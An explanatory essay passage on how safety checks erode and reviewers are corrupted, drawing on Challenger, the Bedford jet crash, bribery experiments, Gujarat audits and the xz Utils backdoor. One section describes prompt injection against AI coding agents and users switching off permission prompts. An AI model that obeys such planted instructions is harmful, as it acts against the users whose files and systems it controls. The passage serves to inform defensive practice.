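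Schedule pressure still mattered in Vaughan's account, mostly through what people took for granted. NASA had promoted the shuttle to Congress as largely able to pay for itself by flying often. Anyone who wanted to halt flights for more tests needed strong numerical evidence, because intuition was not an accepted basis for launch decisions in NASA's engineering culture.

The night before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by phone. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). But their charts also included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F, and evidence of damage on a launch at 75°F. NASA managers attacked the analysis. During a break in the call, four Thiokol managers reversed the recommendation, and nobody objected when the call resumed. The senior NASA decision-maker on the call had already started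 listing the people to contact to cancel the launch.

The demand for numbers was supposed to keep engineers from launching on a hunch, but that night it prevented them from delaying the launch when they only suspected a danger. A procedure that requires strong evidence to stop an action gives little protection against a danger that nobody has measured.

NASA then redesigned the joint, replaced managers and tightened its decision rules, but left much of the schedule and budget pressure in place. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because foam from its fuel tank had damaged its heat shield during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights without disaster, and Vaughan describes the same gradual acceptance of a known problem in both accidents.

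### The Gulfstream crash at Bedford

Unlike Challenger's reviewers, who completed the step before every launch, two business-jet pilots stopped doing theirs. On 31 May 2014, they tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, in a Gulfstream G-IV with the gust lock on. This device holds the flight controls still to prevent wind damage while the plane is parked. The jet overran the runway and caught fire, killing all seven people on board.

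Before takeoff, pilots are supposed to move the controls through their full range, which would have revealed the lock. The plane's data recorder showed that this crew had omitted the full check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015).

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the takeoffs one by one, showing how the habit developed. The table below divides the 176 takeoffs, including the last, at the final full check.

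| Takeoffs | Full check | Partial check | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 14 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 15 to 176 | 0 | 10 | 152 |

The crew did at least part of the check on 57% of the first 14 takeoffs and on 6% of the rest. Dividing the list at the last full check exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap this large. The pilots were already skipping the check when the record begins, so it doesn't show when they started.

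Under their employer's manual, staff who wilfully disregarded procedures could be dismissed. But the chief pilot, who enforced the manual, was one of the two men in the cockpit, and the company did not monitor its flight data. The company passed a safety audit in 2012, but no auditor watched the crew fly. The auditors relied on annual simulator tests, where pilots have good reason to use the checklist.

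The two men had flown almost exclusively with each other for years. The NTSB notes that large airlines often pair pilots who have never met, so both must follow the written procedure because neither knows the other's habits. A fixed pair can drop a step without either noticing anything odd. Finance departments that always assign the same two people to sign payments have a similar weakness, even if both are honest.

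At the NTSB's request, the NBAA, the US trade association for business aviation, reviewed 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) reports the results. Other crews did an incomplete check on 15.6% of the flights and no check on 2.0%, so the Bedford pilots were far worse than average.

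The sample may make the industry look better than it is. Only about 1% of business operators had a flight-data monitoring programme at the time, and those that did were probably more careful than the rest.

Flights with no check fell from 2.8% before the crash, which killed seven people, to 1.5% after it, but were back at 2.0% by the end of 2015. The overall rate, including incomplete checks, hardly changed, from 17.7% between January 2013 and the NTSB's detailed final report in September 2015 to 17.6% in the three months after. Most of these crews did not start doing the whole check after the crash and the report, at least in the short time that the data cover.

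### What Rasmussen and Snook add

Vaughan explains how people reinterpret evidence of danger, but at Bedford there may have been no such evidence. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, offers an explanation that doesn't require any. It describes work as having three limits. The business fails if output costs too much, staff cannot cope if the workload is too heavy, and there is an accident if safety falls too low.

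Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and staff save effort to keep their workload manageable. Both pressures move work towards the limit of safe operation. Staff constantly vary how they do a job and tend to keep the variations that save time or money. Practice can therefore become more dangerous even if nobody decides to take a bigger risk.

Rasmussen also explains why adding layers of protection can hide the decline. If one layer fails and another holds, nothing visible happens, so nobody learns of the failure. The Gulfstream had a second layer, an interlock meant to stop the pilots from advancing the throttles more than 6° while the gust lock was on. The NTSB tested nine other G-IVs and found that their throttles moved three to four times as far. Gulfstream had reviewed drawings to show that the design met the rules, but had not done a functional test. As long as crews released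 the lock or did the check, nobody had a reason to discover that the interlock didn't work.

Rasmussen expects a safety campaign to work only while it keeps countering the pressure to save money and effort. The brief fall in skipped checks after Bedford fits this, although monthly figures vary a lot for other reasons. He prefers to show people where the real danger begins and let them practise near it, because they will gradually use up a large safety margin if they cannot see its purpose.

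Scott Snook, a former military engineer, studied a different consequence of the same process. In 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi aircraft, and the crew of a radar plane that could have warned them communicated poorly. Snook calls the background to this accident practical drift. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes him defining it as "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

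His account adds that several groups can drift separately. Each group adapts its rules to its own daily work while assuming that the others still follow the written ones. The adaptations cause no trouble until the groups suddenly depend on each other. In a company, the accounts clerk may stop making call-backs because the finance director reviews every large payment, while the director approves quickly because she believes the clerk has called. Each practice might be reasonable if the other person still followed the procedure.

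### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Suppose that skipping a step leads to disaster once in every 1,000 times. The chance of skipping it 100 times without incident is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

Nine out of ten people who skip the step 100 times will therefore see nothing go wrong. They will also have saved a little time with each skip, so their experience reinforces the habit.

A clean record does limit how large the risk can be, but the limit is loose. If the risk per skip is *p*, the chance of *n* uneventful skips is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives approximately

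*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Uneventful skips | Chance of this record if the true risk is 1 in 1,000 | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 300 | 74% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

After 173 takeoffs without a full check, the Bedford pilots' own record could not rule out a 1.7% risk per takeoff. Nobody would accept that risk to save the effort of moving the controls. The pilots surely had other reasons to believe the risk was much lower, but their record added little to those reasons.

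The shuttle's 24 successful flights were likewise consistent with a failure risk as high as about 12% per launch. That limit holds only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones, and nobody had launched a shuttle in such cold before. The engineers also had evidence from the damaged rings, which showed how close some of those flights had come to failure.

A single organisation can seldom collect enough experience to justify skipping a step that guards against a rare and expensive disaster. Suppose a call-back costs $5 of a clerk's time and a successful fraud costs $1 million. Skipping the call saves money only if the risk of fraud is below 1 in 200,000 per payment. To establish that from a clean record alone, the company would need to skip about 600,000 calls without a fraud.

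The calculation also assumes that each skip carries the same independent risk. That may be roughly true of a gust lock, which a crew leaves on by accident, but a thief can choose when to act. A criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox, for example, can wait for the company's clerks to stop making call-backs. Until he acts, the company's record is the same as it would be without him.

Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if one predicts it better than the other. "No thief" and "a thief who is waiting" predict the same clean record, so even 1,000 quiet months leave the odds between them unchanged. Meanwhile, the 3/*n* bound would keep falling until the theft.

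A fraudster can also create a record of harmless skips himself. Posing as a new supplier, he might send a series of small invoices and deliver what he promised. Each time clerks pay one without a call-back, they see another skip do no harm. He then sends the large invoice he had planned from the start. The bound that such a record puts on the risk of fraud is more useful against criminals who try companies at random, but only until word of the gap spreads, as it did among the sellers of fake emergency data requests. Planted test requests, like the planted items airports use to test baggage screeners, are better evidence because they show whether the check would stop an attack nobody has tried yet.

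### When departures from procedure are useful

Some safety researchers think that talk of drift and deviance gives written procedures too much credit. As *Rasmussen and practical drift* reports, Sidney Dekker argues that departures from procedure may precede safe outcomes as often as they precede accidents. An investigator who works backwards from a crash will nearly always find a broken rule and may wrongly treat it as the cause. Erik Hollnagel adds that variation in how people work is normally "a drift to success", because they gradually learn to handle situations the procedure's writers didn't foresee.

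Rasmussen says that workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, and points out that civil servants can strike by working according to the rules. An instruction covers one task in isolation, but the person doing it usually has several to do at once. Vaughan adds that staff may innocently break a rule because it is too complicated, too new or too vague, or because it conflicts with what they believe is safe.

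The aviation data partly support Dekker. The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013. Crews intentionally departed from procedure at least once on 49% of them. Finding such a departure on a flight that crashed is therefore weak evidence about the cause, since about half of ordinary flights would have one too. But the NTSB also cites industry data linking these departures with a substantially higher likelihood of later errors. Part of that link may exist because careless crews do both, but the link is still hard to reconcile with the idea that departures are mostly harmless.

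An organisation can distinguish useful adaptation from erosion by asking whether anything still serves the skipped step's purpose. A clerk might stop making call-backs for suppliers she has paid every month for ten years, always into the same account. The call was meant to verify new details, and these suppliers have none. If she later stops calling suppliers who have changed their bank, nothing replaces the check. A log that records only "call-back skipped" would not distinguish the two habits. At Bedford, the pilots did not replace the control check with anything.

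Openness also helps, but Challenger shows that it isn't enough. NASA's engineers recorded the O-ring damage, analysed it and presented it for review before each launch. They might have noticed how far their standard had slipped if every review had compared the rings with the original design, which allowed no damage, as well as with the previous flight. It would also have helped if NASA had decided in advance what finding would make it stop accepting damage, and had given someone without a stake in the schedule the power to enforce that decision. NASA had a formal launch constraint, but the manager who imposed it could also waive it.

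Hollnagel's optimism depends on people learning from what happens. A nurse who changes how she organises a ward sees within days whether patients get their medicines late. Clerks who stop making call-backs learn almost nothing until a fraud happens, so their experience deserves much less weight than hers. Where the danger comes from an adversary, changes to a check should go through someone who can test the check, even if experienced staff all agree that the check is pointless.

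If a departure turns out to be useful, the organisation should write it into the procedure. For example, a hospital can give nurses automatic access to patients who move to their ward. Otherwise new staff have to guess which written rules still count. Many procedures also need shortening. Organisations tend to add a check after every incident, often without telling staff why, and longer procedures encourage shortcuts.

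### Loosened permissions in AI coding agents

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Rehberger is especially worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. He argues that companies know the agent's output is unreliable but still let it take actions with serious consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they relax or drop human oversight and mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security.

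His argument is in one respect stronger than the Challenger comparison suggests, because O-rings could not time their failure for when NASA became less careful. The comparison is also looser in another respect, because NASA moved away from a written design standard over years, whereas many companies using AI agents never had a standard.

According to Anthropic's published data from the summer of 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing permission for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything the user can do on the computer. Not counting these written permissions, 62% of users had used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

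Some of these permissions are broader than they look. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice amounts to the same thing. It is not entirely clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a standing permission. The share of all active users who have effectively switched off the check for shell commands is 48% in the first case and about 24% in the second. A programmer who approves Python because she is tired of confirming test runs may not realise that she has also approved a Python program that deletes her files.

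The share of users with a standing permission was growing by about one percentage point a week. Because a permission stays in the settings file until someone removes it, this share can rise even if users are no more willing to loosen the prompts than before. The proportion of sessions that start in bypass mode would be a better measure of change, but Anthropic gives it for only one period.

Switching off the prompts can be sensible when they work poorly. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If ordinary users do no better, removing the prompts raises the share of dangerous commands that run from 86.4% to 100%. A programmer who sees hundreds of prompts a day might reasonably decide that this small protection isn't worth the interruptions. Users also reject whole plans far more often than single commands, so many of them evidently still review Claude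 Code's work when they think their answer matters.

But few users can have made this decision by measuring what the prompts caught. Most users probably noticed only that nothing bad had happened, which is the evidence that Rehberger warns against relying on. A programmer with 200 uneventful sessions cannot rule out a 1.5% risk of serious damage per session. She also cannot tell from those sessions whether an attacker will later plant instructions in a page that her agent reads.

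Whether she has adapted sensibly also depends on what other protection she has. If the agent runs on a disposable virtual machine with no passwords or customer data, she has replaced the prompts with a limit on the damage it can do. If it runs on a laptop that can log in to her employer's live systems, she may have no other protection. Anthropic's figures do not separate these cases, so they cannot show how much of the loosening is erosion.

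Anthropic responded by changing the control instead of urging people to read more carefully. An automated classifier now reviews commands by default, and while it does, Claude Code ignores any standing permission broad enough to run arbitrary programs. Those permissions remain in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. The new default doesn't automatically replace a mode that someone had already chosen. These users see at most one prompt asking whether to switch, so those who start every session with the checks off can dismiss it and keep doing so.

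## Collusion and the winning over of reviewers

Collusion is an agreement between requester and reviewer, or among reviewers, to defeat a check. A reviewer who takes a bribe knows what the check is for and lets the request through anyway. The Bedford pilots, by contrast, gained nothing from locked controls, and NASA's engineers wanted the O-rings to hold. A reviewer can also lose her independence without any agreement, because the requester hired her, pays her or has worn her down. This is co-optation, and a hotline for reporting bribes doesn't help against it because there is no bribe to report.

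### When a bribe is worth paying

The economist Jean Tirole set out the standard model of collusion in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A principal, such as the owner of a firm, hires an agent to do a job and a supervisor to check on him. The agent knows how easy the job is, but the principal doesn't. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how easy it is, which she can hide but not forge.

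Suppose the supervisor finds proof that the agent's job is easy. Once the principal sees it, he will stop overpaying the agent, so the agent offers her money to say that she found nothing. Any bribe smaller than the overpayment leaves the agent better off. Tirole proposes that the principal reward the supervisor for proof by at least as much as the agent could offer for silence. In Tirole's model, a principal who does this never does worse than one who leaves room for bribes.

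The same reasoning applies to a supplier who has padded an invoice and a reviewer who has noticed. Let *G* be the supplier's gain if she stays silent, and *k* the value to her of each dollar he pays, which is less than a dollar because she has to hide the money. Let *R* be her reward for reporting him, *t* the chance that the deal later comes to light, and *F* what she would then lose. If the supplier ignores his own risk, a deal can benefit both of them only when

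*k·G* > *R* + *t·F*

With a gain of $100,000 and *k* at 0.8, the most he can offer is worth $80,000 to her. If exposure would cost her $300,000 in lost earnings and has a 10% chance of happening, her expected loss is $30,000. The company would then have to offer a reward of at least $50,000 to keep her honest by money alone. If the company raised the chance of exposure to 30%, her expected loss would be $90,000, and no reward would be needed.

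Large rewards may tempt a reviewer who can fabricate evidence to frame honest suppliers, a risk the model excludes by assumption. A company should therefore pay only for proof that somebody else can verify.

Tirole also assumes that both sides keep their bargain, but no court will enforce a bribe. The supplier may pay and get nothing, or the reviewer may approve the invoice and never be paid, so they need some reason to trust each other.

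A supplier can also pay a reviewer in advance not to look, so that she never finds any evidence to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. They found that the principal can ignore it when checking costs little and is likely to turn something up. A reward for proof then makes looking profitable for the reviewer, so the supplier would have to pay her more not to look.

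### How much a second reviewer adds

With the figures above and no reward, a reviewer would want a bribe of at least $37,500, since $37,500 × 0.8 is $30,000. Bribing two reviewers would cost the supplier $75,000 and still leave him a profit, but bribing three would cost $112,500, more than he stands to gain.

Each extra reviewer is also another person who might report him. Suppose each reviewer he approaches reports the offer with probability 0.3 and otherwise accepts it. If reviewers decide independently, he succeeds 70% of the time with one reviewer, 49% (0.7 × 0.7) with two, and 34% with three.

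The gain disappears if the second reviewer always does what the first does, for example because they are close friends. The person trying to get past them then succeeds 70% of the time again, although the company is paying two reviewers. If the second reviewer copies the first in half of all cases and otherwise decides alone, that person's chance of success is 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 60%.

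Shared blind spots also make a pair of honest reviewers less effective, but colluding reviewers can talk a reluctant partner into the deal. Adding a second reviewer might therefore make corruption more likely than it was with one.

### Bribery experiments with pairs of officials

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found this in an experiment with 192 participants in Munich. A participant playing a briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter tripled the amount. The official could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return the favour. Returning the favour cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16, and cost the public 24. The public's loss fell on other participants in most sessions, and in two it reduced a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

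Some bribers faced one official and others faced two, who had to agree. If the two disagreed, each saw the other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for a minute. If they hadn't agreed by then, the honest option took effect automatically, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

Lone officials completed the corrupt deal in 25% of cases. Pairs completed it in 47% of cases when each official received the full bribe, and in 42% when they had to share one.

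The discussion between the officials explains the increase. In the version with full bribes, the pair initially disagreed in 32% of cases, and 73% of those ended in a corrupt deal. If every official who first said no had vetoed the deal, pairs would have completed only 24% of deals, or 22% in the version with a shared bribe, slightly below the 25% for lone officials. This calculation assumes that officials would have given the same first answers if they had known that no discussion would follow, and some might not have.

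Of 132 statements in their messages, 56% argued for doing whatever would bring in more bribes, which sometimes meant refusing a small one so that the briber would send more. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others. When somebody raised it, the reply was usually about money, and most of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

Schikora's game had only 28 pairs of officials, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A more important limit is that officials could block a deal but not report anyone. In the example with a 0.3 chance of reporting, the whole benefit of the second reviewer comes from reporting. The game removes that benefit but keeps the opportunity for persuasion.

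Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, also found that groups behaved more corruptly than individuals in both China and Germany, whether paying or taking bribes. The only exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups. All-male groups were the most corrupt in Germany, but mixed groups were the most corrupt in China, so the results don't give employers a general rule about whom to pair.

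Two other experiments found some benefit from a second person. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the pair on the briber's side. This made no difference in a single round, but pairs offered less in bribes when the game was repeated. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that a four-eyes rule significantly reduced corruption because it made the outcome less certain for the briber. When they added intermediaries who knew the lowest bribe an official would accept, the rule no longer reduced corruption.

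The second official had different effects in these studies. Schikora's officials could talk privately and learned over ten rounds that the briber would keep paying, so a second official added another argument for taking the money. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, a second official mainly made it harder to guess what bribe would work, and an informed intermediary removed that uncertainty. Repetition alone cannot explain the disagreement, because repeated rounds went with more corruption among Schikora's pairs but fewer bribes from Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's pairs. The experiments also used different rules and participants, so a trial that varied only the chance to talk would be more informative than another general test of "four eyes".

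A four-eyes rule protects an employer better if the two reviewers decide separately, each can safely report the other, and outsiders cannot find out which reviewers would take a bribe.

### Dishonesty that benefits both partners

Two people can cheat together without discussing it. In *The collaborative roots of corruption* (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi had pairs of participants roll dice in private. The first player rolled and reported a number. The second saw that report before rolling and reporting their own. If the reports matched, each player received that many euros, so two sixes paid them six euros each. Otherwise, neither got anything.

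Honest pairs would match in about 17% of rounds, but these pairs reported a match in about 82%. People who rolled both dice alone and kept the money reported a match in about 55%, so having a partner made lying more common even though nobody had to propose lying. The first player could signal willingness to lie just by reporting a suspicious run of sixes.

Matches fell to about 42% when only the first player gained from the second player's lie. Changing either player's pay had almost the same effect, although only the second player could produce a match by lying. Paying a reviewer the same whatever she decides could therefore weaken joint dishonesty even if the requester still gains. The players rolled dice for a few euros, whereas partners in a fraudulent payment risk their jobs. But a bonus shared by a sales manager and the colleague who approves his contracts creates the same kind of common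 interest.

### What frauds by several people cost

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, studied 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* reports that the median loss was almost six times as large when three or more people took part as when one person acted alone.

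Losses are usually much larger when several people are involved in a fraud, which gives companies a reason to spend more on separating reviewers where the sums are large. But the sixfold difference doesn't establish that collusion multiplies the loss from a given fraud by six. Large frauds may simply need more people. Groups may also be more likely to include someone senior, and frauds by owners and executives had median losses more than nine times those of frauds by ordinary employees. Investigators can also count only the frauds they find, and a group that controls every signature may be the hardest to catch.

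### Coinbase's support agents

A requester needs to corrupt only one person if that person alone can give him what he wants. In May 2025 the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had offered cash to its overseas support agents and persuaded a small group of them to copy customer data (Coinbase, 2025). The data covered fewer than 1% of its monthly users, or tens of thousands of people, according to Weiss and Roberts (2025). The criminals used the data to trick customers into sending them money.

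On 11 May the attacker demanded $20 million in Bitcoin to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, promised to reimburse the customers, and offered $20 million for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025) puts the expected cost at $180 million to $400 million and notes that the bribed agents worked for outside contractors.

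When any one of hundreds of agents can open a customer's record alone, an attacker needs to win over only one, so adding staff helps him. If a payment needs two signatures, he must win over both signatories. As with repeated login prompts, more attempts improve his chances. If 2% of agents would take a bribe, he will probably find one by approaching 100. An agent who reports him warns the company, but an anonymous attacker can still approach the next agent.

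Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025) reports that in the months before the ransom email, Coinbase had caught support agents collecting information they didn't need for their work and had dismissed them immediately. The company concluded that the cases were part of one campaign only after the email arrived. Each dismissal removed a bribed agent but left the person offering the bribes free to recruit another. Comparing the cases might have exposed that person sooner, although the agents had good reason to deny being paid.

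Tirole's reward is hard to apply here. If the data was worth close to $20 million to the attacker, no company could afford to outbid him for every support agent. It would be cheaper to reduce *G*, the gain from corrupting one person, by limiting how many records each agent can open and showing her only the customers who have contacted her.

### Auditors whom the polluters paid

The best evidence on how reviewers are won over comes from factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who sent readings of the plant's air and water pollution to the state regulator. An honest auditor therefore risked losing the client to a more lenient one.

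Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reform of this system over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

Late in the second year, technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to some of the plants and measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors. Under the old rules, auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

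Audit prices suggest that some auditors never took the measurements. Plants under the old rules paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

A client and an auditor collude when the client pays for a report with an agreed result. But an auditor who only wants to be hired again next year can report a number just below the limit without any offer or agreement. The trial does not show how much of the false reporting came from collusion and how much from this incentive, and its reform addressed both.

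The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, in what the researchers call back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

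Even a 20% rate of back-checks is a substantial threat to an auditor who falsifies many reports. If plants are selected independently, an auditor who falsifies reports for ten plants faces an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of them will be back-checked.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules. Their honesty evidently depended on who chose and paid them, so dismissing a few bad auditors would not have fixed the old system. The reform didn't end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, while the back-checks found 14% there.

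About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, puts the reduction at 28%. Water pollution accounted for most of it, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

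The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from honest reports, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. There is some evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped. When this began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system. But auditors also learned their first-year accuracy scores at about that time, which may have alerted them that someone was checking their work. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on each other. Without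 back-checks, for instance, auditors could take a higher fee and still submit the same numbers.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefit at $7,300 per plant and the cost at $1,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. In 2015 the state adopted rules requiring random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed price.

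### Reviewers on the requester's payroll

An employee who reviews her own employer's work may have more to lose than an outside auditor, who can replace a lost client. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed employees of aircraft makers to do part of its certification work, because it has too few engineers of its own and the makers know their aircraft best. The FAA used to appoint these employees, who reported to it directly. Boeing began selecting and managing them itself under a system it entered in 2009.

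Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software relied on a faulty reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the representatives who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

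The committee also found that several representatives knew of a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. None of them told the FAA. Nobody needed to bribe them, because they shared an employer, a schedule and a workplace with the people whose work they were checking.

A survey about pressure doesn't show that pressure changed any particular decision. Deception also played a part. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software, and an independent engineer given the same false information might have approved it too.

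In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each representative and prohibited managers from interfering with the representatives' work. In February 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA reported that Boeing's own reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still influence a representative's salary and layoff ranking. The company still paid its reviewers after the reform changed who approved them, whereas the researchers in Gujarat changed both who approved the reviewers and who paid them.

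### Replacing a tired gatekeeper

The attack on xz Utils, a free data-compression tool included in most versions of Linux, shows how a requester can become the reviewer. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained the software for years and decided which changes to accept. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful fixes.

In the spring of 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby, that he had been struggling with his mental health, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By early 2023 Jia Tan could approve changes and publish new versions.

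In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor that would have let whoever held the key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual, investigated, and exposed the backdoor on 29 March. Most widely used versions of Linux had not yet adopted the new release.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The accounts that pressed Collin had almost no other history online, so many researchers suspect that the same people controlled them. If so, Collin was dealing with a single requester who appeared to be several dissatisfied users, much as two colluding reviewers provide only one review.

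Collin had reasonable grounds for his decision, since he needed help and Jia Tan had done good work for more than a year. But appointing a reviewer delegates all the decisions that reviewer will later make, so it deserves a stricter check than any single code change. A project could require a maintainer from another established project to confirm such an appointment.

A second reviewer of the public code might still have missed the attack, because Jia Tan disguised most of the harmful code as test data and put the instructions that activated it only in the downloadable package. Somebody who built the program from the public code and compared the result with the package could have found the discrepancy without judging whether Jia Tan was trustworthy.

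### Small favours before a large one

A requester can also build a relationship with a reviewer in a few weeks. Matt Donahue, the former FBI agent who founded the screening company Kodex, described a hypothetical case to Krebs on Security. An impostor with a hacked government email account asks a company to freeze a customer's account. He doesn't ask for information or money, so the request seems harmless, and the employee who handles it feels valued. Days or weeks later he returns and asks her to transfer the frozen funds to a wallet that investigators supposedly control.

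Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. In a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, a caller asked women to let a team of men go through their cupboards for two hours. Of the women who had earlier answered a few questions for him, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who received only the large request. Later studies have usually found a smaller effect. Donahue's impostor may gain more from the technique than a stranger on the phone, because the freeze also gives him a case number and a contact who remembers him.

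The company could send the second request to a different employee, who owes the impostor nothing. She should verify it from the beginning, without first seeing a note that a colleague has already dealt with this officer.

### Remedies for deals and for dependence

Collusion requires an offer, so a company can fight it by making offers risky. Competition authorities do this with cartels by sparing the first member who confesses. A company could similarly promise not to dismiss a reviewer who admits to taking a bribe before anyone else reports it. Each partner then has to worry that the other will confess first. The promise would do little for a Boeing representative who feared for her job, because she had no deal to confess and needed someone else to decide her pay.

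Assigning reviewers at random makes them harder to win over or bribe. They don't have to please requesters to get more work, and requesters don't know in advance whom to bribe. Suppose that three of a company's ten reviewers would take a bribe, and that a supplier seeking approval knows which. If he can choose his reviewer, he always succeeds. If the company draws one at random, his chance is 30%. If it draws two and both must approve, his chance is 3/10 × 2/9, or about 7%.

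A resubmitted request should go back to the same reviewer. If each request needs only one reviewer, and a requester can withdraw it whenever he gets an honest one and resubmit it to another chosen at random, his chance of getting a colluding reviewer rises from 30% on one attempt to 83% over five. Some police officers in Utah did something similar when they held back warrant applications until a more favourable judge came on duty.

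Rotation, which moves reviewers to new requesters after a fixed time, limits how much trust a corrupt pair can build. In an experiment published in 2004, Klaus Abbink found less bribery when officials and bribers changed partners every round than when they stayed together. But rotation does little against co-optation if the requester picks the next reviewer. Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but auditors still had to please whoever might hire them next. Rotation also loses the knowledge a reviewer has built up about a requester. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books.

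| Remedy | Effect on collusion | Effect on co-optation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards or leniency for reporting an offer | Strong, if reports are safe to make | None, because there is no offer |
| Reviewers decide separately | Stops one from recruiting the other | Weak, if both depend on the requester |
| Someone else appoints and pays the reviewer | Weak alone, since she can still take a bribe | Strong |
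| Random assignment | Strong, if requesters cannot draw again | Strong, if pay is independent too |
| Rotation | Moderate | Weak, if the requester picks the successor |
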